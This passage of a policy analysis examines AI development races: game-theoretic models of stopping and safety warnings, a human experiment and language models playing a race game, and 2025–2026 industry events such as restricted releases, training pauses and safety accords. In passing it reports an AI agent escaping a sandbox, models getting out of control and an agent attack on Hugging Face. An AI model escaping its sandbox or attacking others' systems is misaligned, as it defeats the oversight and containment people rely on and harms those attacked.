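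### When firms doubt each other

Real developers aren't sure how their rivals will behave. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a firm's rival is "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. They define trust as a firm's belief that its rival is rational and will stop when that is in its interest.

If trust is low, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium. If trust is high, stopping first is worth the risk, and two rational firms become less likely to race forever as trust increases. At intermediate trust, rational firms may all stop at once, each expecting the others to do the same, or they may never stop.

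At some levels of trust, faster news can prevent the good outcome, in which both firms stop. If two firms expect to stop on the same day, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for proof means a long period of unnecessary danger, so a firm is better off stopping as planned. Faster news makes waiting less dangerous, but if both firms wait, neither ever stops. Speeding up news further solves the problem, because a firm that stops first can then count on a rational rival to follow almost immediately.

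In the numerical example, when each firm sees about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational, the two can stop together if news takes, on average, either more than about 2.3 years or less than about seven months. They never stop if the delay is between those two values. An agreement that shortened the delay from three years to one would therefore make things worse, while one that shortened it to three months would help.

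This is a real objection to treating every increase in transparency as progress, but in the example it applies only when each firm puts the chance that the other is rational between about 7 and 12 per cent. Above that range, faster news never removes the possibility of stopping. The range would differ with other assumptions about danger and profits, and nobody knows what chance AI developers give their rivals of being rational.

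Drawing on the paper, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Import AI 468* (2026) that slowing or pausing AI would require companies to share information about the state of their development, together with tools for verifying that information and any slowdown. He compared this to nuclear arms control.

The firms in the model need to know whether a rival has stopped. Published training methods are poor evidence of that because they describe a finished AI system, not the next one. An inspector who knew which training runs were under way would be more useful, even if the inspector kept the methods secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators of this kind in their later paper on pacing.

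*Racing to Ruin* also depends on two simplifications that may not suit AI. The first is that a firm that stops cannot start again. If it could, there would no longer be a definite stopping point, and threats to resume could support an earlier stop or keep the race going for longer. The second is that the danger ends when development does. If finished systems remained dangerous, stopping would protect the firms less. A severe but constant danger would give them no reason to stop, because they would face it either way, and only the prospect of greater danger would restrain them.

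### When a warning gives progress away

A developer may reveal its progress without meaning to. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement warned the people who could repair the software, but it also let competitors know that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can either publish a warning or say nothing. A warning lets defenders reduce the chance of an accident that would harm everyone. It contains no methods or test scores, but a rival can still infer that the laboratory is probably ahead, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects.

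The rival then chooses whether to make its next research investment sooner. If the danger is confirmed, the rival has less reason to hurry, since an accident would hurt it too. But it has more to gain from catching up quickly if the laboratory is advanced and its lead is small enough to overcome. Advanced laboratories lose most when a rival speeds up, so they are more likely to keep their findings secret. A sensible rival therefore treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than the same finding in a compulsory report.

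Suppose 60 per cent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced (*q* = 0.6). A rival will consider speeding up only if it thinks the laboratory issuing the warning is at least 50 per cent likely to be advanced (*u* = 0.5). When the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 (*K*_H = 2) and a less advanced one loses 1 (*K*_L = 1). Publishing a warning also has a direct cost, for example for checking the evidence. This cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5 (*C* = 5). The laboratory's reward for reporting, *b*, includes its own benefit from a safer world and anything others pay it.

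With a reward of 2, the rival in equilibrium reacts to warnings just often enough to keep the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory at 50 per cent. If the rival never reacted, advanced and less advanced laboratories would report equally often. A warning would then have a 60 per cent chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, and the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always reacted, advanced laboratories would lose everything they gained by reporting and would stay silent. Warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to speed up.

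Ding's formula for the reward at which the rival always reacts is *K*_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*_H − *K*_L)/(*q* − *u*), which is 4 in this example. At lower rewards, the chance that a warning sets off the rival is *b*/4. The results for two rewards are:

| | Reward of 1 | Reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a finding | 10% | 20% |
| Less advanced laboratories that report a finding | 15% | 30% |
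| All findings that lead to a warning | 12% | 24% |
| Chance that a warning sets off the rival | 25% | 50% |
| Findings that lead to a warning and a faster rival | 3% | 12% |

Doubling the reward doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one leads the rival to speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. The mix of laboratories sending the warnings stays the same. A regulator who checked only whether the warnings were accurate and who had sent them would conclude that the policy was working and miss that the race had sped up.

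### When warnings still make accidents less likely

Despite this, Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory receives no outside reward for them. Its only reason to report is then that it would itself suffer from the accident. Because reporting is burdensome and adds danger from a faster rival, the laboratory will report only if the protection outweighs both.

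An outside reward breaks that link, because a laboratory may then publish a warning that makes an accident more likely. The reward can be money, favourable publicity or legal protection. In Ding's example, defenders who receive a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. If those figures applied to the laboratories in the table, a warning would reduce the risk by an average of 2 points when the reward was 1, but by only 1 point when it was 2. Laboratories would publish twice as many warnings at the higher reward, so the total benefit would be the same. That total would be greatest at a reward of 1.5 and would shrink towards zero as the reward approached 3.

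An outside reward for reporting can still be worthwhile. A laboratory that would suffer little from an accident reports too seldom because it ignores most of the harm to others. Ding finds that a limited subsidy makes accidents least likely in that case, and that no subsidy is best when the laboratory itself would lose enough from an accident.

A confidential channel to defenders works better than a larger reward in Ding's example. If laboratories can also send findings privately to a smaller group of defenders, who reduce the risk by 2 points instead of 3, some advanced laboratories do so. These laboratories will issue public warnings only if the rival seldom reacts. The chance that the rival reacts to a public warning falls from 61 to 8 per cent, and the total reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. This supports the middle position's use of confidential reports,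 although it assumes that the rival never learns about them.

The evidence that warnings speed up real rivals is thin. Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. That announcement also included some test results, so competitors didn't have to infer everything from the warning. There is clearer evidence that developers react to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it began work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But those rumours were about a mathematical prize, not a danger, so they lacked the deterrent effect that a warning has in Ding's model.

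### What has to be visible

The models suggest that seeing a rival's progress calms a race in two situations. In the first, the follower is too far behind to catch up by taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that such rivals compete less, and Ding expects that news of an unbeatable lead would discourage investment. In the second, the rivals may be level, but each fears a disaster, can quickly see whether the other has stopped, and trusts the other enough to act on what it sees.

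The effect of seeing a rival's progress is hardest to predict when the rivals are level, because the models give different results. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, countries are in the most danger when they know they are level and the race is decisive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are always level while both are racing, yet they stop if they can observe each other immediately. The countries compete for a single prize and can't respond to a rival's move, while the firms earn profits throughout and lose little by stopping if the other follows. Two AI developers that both expected the next model to settle the race would be more like the countries. Seeing each other's test scores would probably make them hurry, and they would have a reason to wait only if they could verify a joint halt.

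Followers who are far behind need evidence of the gap, and level rivals need evidence of what the other is doing now. Neither needs the other's training methods. The best argument for publishing methods is that they are hard to fake. Khrushchev could boast about missiles he didn't have, but anyone with enough computing power can check whether a published method works. Anyone who can check it can also use it, however. Letting independent testers examine the finished model would prove what it can do without giving a follower the means to build one.

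## Whether closer competition makes developers cut corners

Publishing methods usually helps followers more than the leader, so its effect on safety depends partly on how a developer's position in the race affects the risks it takes. If developers are most reckless when they are nearly level, publication increases the danger by narrowing the gap. If followers are more reckless than leaders, letting them catch up might lead them to take fewer risks. Followers that are far behind may give up, and publication could bring them back into the race.

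### Who gains most from a gamble

In the basic race model, near-equals take the most risk, because the size of a leader's lead limits how much safety work it can do without being overtaken. But Stafford and colleagues find that followers can be more dangerous in some races. In their model, two countries gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a country can wait until it knows more, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version improves the country's chances of winning but increases the danger to both.

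A simplified calculation shows how a follower might choose. Assume the leader will win safely unless the follower launches its system now. If the follower launches, it has a 10 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent risk of causing a disaster, and in the remaining 80 per cent of cases the leader still wins. As in the basic race model, the follower values its own victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and the leader's victory at 1 minus enmity (*e*). If enmity is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.2 and launching 0.26, so the follower launches. If enmity is 0.4, waiting is worth 0.6 and launching 0.58, so it waits.

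In general, the follower launches if its enmity *e* is greater than *d*/(*d* + *w*), where *d* is the risk of disaster and *w* is the follower's chance of winning. If the follower is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 2 per cent, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.83, so even a follower with enmity of 0.8 gives up.

Now suppose the follower catches up and can build the same system with a 1 per cent risk of disaster. The more hostile follower still launches, but the risk falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The less hostile one, which had been waiting, now launches too, so the risk rises from zero to 1 per cent. This is roughly why Stafford and colleagues find that a close race is safer than an unequal one only if enmity is high and the follower is already fairly capable. They assume that a follower that has caught up prefers the safer system to a stronger, riskier one.

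If the leader expects a reckless follower to cause a disaster, it may launch a riskier system than it otherwise would, to end the race first.

Publishing the leader's methods is most dangerous when a follower with no hope of winning gains just enough from them to make a gamble worthwhile. A very hostile follower that was already gambling might become safer, but only if it learns from the methods how to control its system as well as how to build it. If the methods made its system more powerful but no safer, *w* would rise and *d* would stay the same, making the gamble more attractive.

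A leader that publishes can't choose which followers benefit. In a version of the model with three countries, the safest arrangement is sometimes two leaders and one follower, so helping one follower may be better than helping both or neither. With a private bargain, like the one in *The IAEA Solution*, the leader could help only one. But when the rewards for winning are high, whether such a bargain prevents a race depends on the size of the gap.

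Other models also reach different conclusions about closely matched firms. Fudenberg and Koh point to economists' work from the 1980s on research races, in which firms that fall behind become discouraged. In their own model of pacing, evenly matched firms sometimes pause together.

### When unsafe conduct spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models many developers who compete in pairs and copy whichever strategy has been most successful. An unsafe developer advances *s* times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability *p* of suffering a setback in which it loses everything.

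If the final prize is close and very large, earnings along the way hardly matter. Two safe developers finish together and get half the prize each. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but they finish *s* times sooner, so each earns *s* times as much as a safe developer would in the same time. However, each unsafe developer loses its earnings with probability *p*. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

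Safe conduct survives only if the risk is higher than that, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet either kind. Its earnings against the two kinds add up to 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 if it is safe, and (1 − *p*) × 3*s*/2 if it is unsafe. Safety does better only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, all the developers would gain if everyone were safe, but unsafe conduct still spreads. Below 33 per cent, developers do better by taking the risk, counting only their own gains and losses.

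When the prize is distant, regular earnings matter more and safe conduct survives more easily. At a setback risk of 60 per cent, unsafe developers dominate short races, while safe developers and those that copy their rival's last move dominate long ones. Publishing training methods could therefore encourage recklessness by bringing the finish closer for everyone, and it could also do so by adding competitors. In a short race with more than two teams, safe conduct no longer survives without regulation at any level of risk, because a single unsafe team can beat all the others.

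These results assume that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found that unsafe conduct was much rarer when a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few. Giving everyone the same small number of rivals made almost no difference.

### An experiment with people

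In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and included 338 in the main analysis. Most of the rest ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The average age was 28.5, and 44 per cent came from South Africa.

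Participants played in pairs, each running a company. Each round, both chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe one, which advanced them 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit for the round if both chose the safe move and 2 if both chose the unsafe one. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

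Unsafe moves also created a risk of a setback, in which a player lost everything earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. A player who had played unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a player who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk. Players could see their rival's past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

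Neither of the two main predictions registered in advance held up. The researchers expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but unsafe moves made up 56 per cent of choices in both groups. The difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a paid gamble before the race, to predict unsafe moves, but it didn't.

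The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how the first participants behaved. Players in this group chose unsafe moves 64 per cent of the time, which differed from each of the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049 for both comparisons). Among other differences between the groups, 69 per cent of players in the 10 per cent group were from South Africa, against 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the difference in unsafe moves was no longer significant.

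People responded to risk much less sharply than evolutionary theory predicts. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a model adapted to this game predicts unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 per cent at the three risk levels. The observed figures were 64, 56 and 56 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit by assuming that players often chose almost at random.

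The result in the paper's title comes from analyses the researchers had not planned. In these, the strongest predictor of each move after the first round was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just played unsafe, a player's odds of playing unsafe were 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. But in their preregistered model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others overall, the odds were only 1.3 times as high and the result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057).

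The evidence about falling behind is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third (*p* = 0.048), but this effect was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (*p* = 0.11). Players who had just made an unsafe move showed the opposite pattern and were more likely to make another if they were ahead. In a simpler analysis that ignored these differences, followers were no more likely than leaders to make unsafe moves.

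The rules also encouraged followers to take risks. A player who expected to lose had no reason to play safe, since losers couldn't suffer a setback and an unsafe move always paid 1.4 units more for that round. By contrast, a follower that caused a real AI disaster could harm itself and everyone else. Because every race had two players who started level, the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller gap or an extra competitor makes people more reckless. It gives better, though still tentative, evidence that recklessness spreads from one player to another. If so, one careless developer that used published methods to enter a race might make the others more reckless.

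### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported results from seven language models playing the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. It was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what Claude Sonnet 5 did, as it was for people, while the gap between the players was the best predictor for GPT-5-nano.

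In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. But when the researchers told it to play as an executive who liked taking risks, it chose unsafe moves more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). They suspect this is because unsafe moves are faster, so players who already take risks tend to get ahead. This also makes it hard to tell how being ahead affected the human players.

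This is weak evidence about how companies behave. The wording of the instructions often mattered more than the state of the race. Changing a model's assigned personality from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised its share of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points. A model can also make plausible moves without understanding how the game works. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but could work out how a move would change the game only 22 per cent of the time. Unlike companies, the models also had no investors to satisfy and no liability for accidents.

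### After DeepSeek published R1

DeepSeek challenged its rivals on 20 January 2025 by releasing R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company published the model's weights and a paper on how it had trained R1 with reinforcement learning. BGR reported that shares in several large technology companies plummeted because of news that R1 had cost a fraction as much to train as OpenAI's o1. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's store.

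Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 27 January: he called R1 impressive, welcomed the new competitor and wrote "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He added that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue its research roadmap, as Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* also reported.

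This is direct evidence that a leader meant to hurry because a follower had come closer, but it is unclear what OpenAI did differently as a result. BGR guessed that Altman meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled in December. OpenAI released a smaller version, o3-mini, on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would be ready in about two weeks. The full o3 followed in April. Altman didn't say whether OpenAI would save time by shortening its safety tests or by cutting something else.

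The timing of spending plans is no more useful as evidence. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres, on 21 January. A project of that size can't have been a response to a model released the day before.

Even if R1 did speed up OpenAI's releases, its published methods may not have been the reason. DeepSeek released a strong model, its weights, a training paper and a cheap, popular app at almost the same time. OpenAI already had a reasoning model, so it probably learned more from R1 about how close DeepSeek was than about how to train one. An equally cheap and capable model whose methods were secret might have worried OpenAI as much. Better evidence that publishing methods leads developers to cut corners would be a case in which some developers used R1's methods to catch up and their rivals then shortened their safety tests.

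### Less time for testing

The best-known evidence of shorter testing also concerns OpenAI. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, compared with several months previously. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months to do so, and said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

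The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and the rivals it named were Meta, Google and xAI. Google and xAI keep most of their training methods secret, so a developer can feel pressed for time even when its rivals don't publish their methods. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. If so, a shorter test might find as much as a longer one did, although automation doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought to test for.

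That same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The new version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. This is similar to the experiment, in which players took more risks after a rival had done so. If a leading developer published its methods, more developers could build the kind of system that might trigger this clause.

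Companies have since tried to agree on common standards. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, as Gan notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's model suggests that competition would undo part of the benefit of a common safety standard. If a standard made every lab raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would also raise the share used to make models more capable, from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would still fall, from 75 to 54 per cent.

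## Whether developers with a lead use it for caution

The case for secrecy depends on a developer with a lead using some of it for safety. A lead makes this possible, but the developer could just as easily use the time to train its next model and get further ahead.

Good evidence of caution would be a case where a developer that believed it was ahead delayed a system for safety reasons, lost something by waiting, and used the time for safety work. Such cases are hard to identify. Companies also have commercial reasons to delay a model that behaves badly, and outsiders rarely know how far ahead a company thinks it is or what its staff did during the delay.

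### Cases before 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. It withheld the full model until November, saying people might use it to produce fake news or spam. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it lost little by waiting, and some critics accused it of seeking publicity. Openness about methods also limited what the delay could achieve. OpenAI's paper described the model well enough that two computer science graduates built and released a similar one by August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

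Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't offer it to the public. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers told staff that wrong answers would do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. But the New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and in February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. This fits the argument about leads quite well, since Google was careful while it thought it had time and became less careful when a rival got ahead. But waiting also protected Google's reputation and its search business, so safety may not have been its main reason for waiting.

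Self-interest is a less convincing explanation of what Anthropic did in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, giving up the chance to launch before ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it didn't want to speed up AI progress, and that it had begun offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay probably did little to slow the industry, because OpenAI started the rush to release chatbots a few months later.

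OpenAI's own record from those months is mixed. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, released it in March 2023, and said it had spent more than six months making it safer. But during that time it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, which did more than anything else to make its rivals hurry. Microsoft also put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before the official release. OpenAI had asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the industry, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect. OpenAI reported this in the model's system card but released GPT-4 without the extra delay.

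### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Its programme Project Glasswing instead gave access to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had models as good. Anthropic also promised them up to $100 million in free use.

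This case meets several of the conditions. Anthropic thought its model was well ahead at finding security flaws, it gave up sales to most customers, and the organisations with access used the time for defence.

Critics called the announcement marketing, and Altman said that Anthropic was using fear to sell its product. Others suspected that the company lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone. Either claim could be partly true even if the danger was real. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model that month and found that it was the first to complete a simulated attack on the institute's small, weakly defended network. Not all of Anthropic's investors thought its warnings were good for business, and some wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

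A more serious objection is that Anthropic restricted other people's use of its models but not its own. In June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a stricter test, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Howard argued that if the leading laboratory wanted to slow AI's improvement of itself, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it, so that the frontier would stay where it was and the leader would gain no extra power. Howard, who doesn't want a slowdown himself, said Anthropic had done the opposite.

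Howard's proposal would have been a poor way to handle Mythos Preview, because it would have given attackers access to the model along with everyone else. But he identified a real gap in this kind of caution. Keeping a model from the public reduces misuse, including by hackers, but it can still extend the leading company's advantage because the company remains free to use the model to build its next one.

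### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI went further that summer by interrupting training. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It planned to slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company meant to release next. OpenAI had used the pause to strengthen and test its research environments and to monitor its models more widely. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

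In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any development because of safety concerns. OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

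OpenAI did slow down alone, but its own safety policy had committed it to pausing at the Critical level, and both pauses followed incidents in which its models had got out of control. The company denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the attack on Hugging Face, though it said the attack had made the work more urgent. These pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes obey its own rules and respond to accidents. They are weaker evidence of what a leader does with spare time, especially since Karpf thought Anthropic was ahead by then.

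Anthropic didn't follow. It said its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month later, Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Despite this, developers kept releasing new models through the autumn. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and the testing company Artificial Analysis counted it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Google had limited one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users, but companies often launch products this way, so that alone is not evidence of caution. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's progress partly to AI improving itself, the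 process that Amodei wanted to slow.

Frequent releases make it hard for a rival to believe that anyone else is slowing down. A company that releases often isn't necessarily careless, since it can test a minor update quickly.

### What safety policies allow if a rival is less careful

The largest developers' published policies on dangerous capabilities partly depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 policy lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that relaxing its own requirements wouldn't meaningfully add to it. In August 2026 the company said it would rewrite the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

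Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would add only a little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

That policy also committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements, but the company weakened that promise in February 2026. TIME reported that under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it made little sense to promise to stop alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

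This policy rests on nearly the same reasoning as the case for secrecy. Anthropic promises to be cautious when it has a lead, so a rival that catches up removes one of the conditions for a delay. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead. Several companies take turns scoring highest on different tests, so Anthropic's leaders could honestly conclude that nobody is ahead and that the promise doesn't apply.

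Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy had a broader condition. The company said it might adopt the policy's measures only if other developers adopted similar ones, because some protections do little good unless everyone uses them. For example, guarding a model's weights achieves less if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another company.

A company has some reason to relax its safeguards when a rival already has, but this reasoning can weaken safeguards at every company. Once two companies have relaxed theirs, a third can cite both as justification. Each may be right that its own decision adds little risk, even though their decisions together add a lot.

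### Calls to slow down together

Company leaders said throughout 2026 that they would like to move more slowly if others did too. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. Asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so. Amodei agreed that slower would be better but said that rival countries were building the same technology. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if that rivalry didn't exist.

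In June, Anthropic said it wouldn't pause alone because doing so would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories to agree on when it should start and end, and on who would oversee it.

Employees of the leading companies made the same point in July in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatures. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, so some of the people describing this pressure were also in a position to resist it.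 They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing down, but didn't promise to slow down themselves.

Amodei made a more specific proposal on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had new cause for worry because AI was now speeding up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

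Amodei wanted democratic countries to coordinate with each other and then with China, and he wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was giving evaluators this access. Evaluators could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but they wouldn't slow it down themselves. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he was not at that point offering to give up any of Anthropic's lead.

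Karpf noted that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Kanchwala wrote in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing didn't mean stopping.

The companies' main joint commitment that month was the White House accord of 29 September. Besides the safety controls and audits, each company promised that a committee of its board would read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text left open the possibility of making these steps law. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) more critically summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

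The accord might make a later slowdown easier to verify, since an auditor already working with a company could check what it is training. But the accord gave the signatories no reason to expect one another to slow down in the meantime.

### The people who left

Some staff had stopped believing that their employers would be careful enough. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety days before Amodei's September essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

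On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading companies.

Resignations are useful evidence because the people who left knew what went on inside and gave up well-paid jobs. But two departures from companies with thousands of staff can't show what most employees think, and those who stay also have reasons, some of them financial. OpenAI's August pauses support its claim that it sometimes slows down, but Robinson's complaint about the culture concerns how the company behaves the rest of the time.

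Amodei answers such critics that a careful company can improve the others, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

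If he is right about recruitment, Bengio's appeal could work in the same way. A company that lost good researchers because it moved too fast would have a reason to slow down. But the researchers who leave might be the ones most likely to argue for delay the next time the company had a lead. Which effect is larger probably depends on how hard they are to replace and how much the company listened to them.

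Other sceptics doubt developers' warnings about danger as well as their commitment to caution. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported the view that Anthropic's warnings were a business strategy, meant to attract regulation of frontier AI while the company kept racing to develop it. On that view, a pause would be mostly for show. It is easier to suspect this of a company that only talks about slowing down than of one that does slow down.

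### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the models' alignment and the security of their weights. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the decision.

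*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also took other steps. It stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse were better. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to improve later ones. This last step is a small version of what Howard had asked for, but it doesn't include giving everyone else access.

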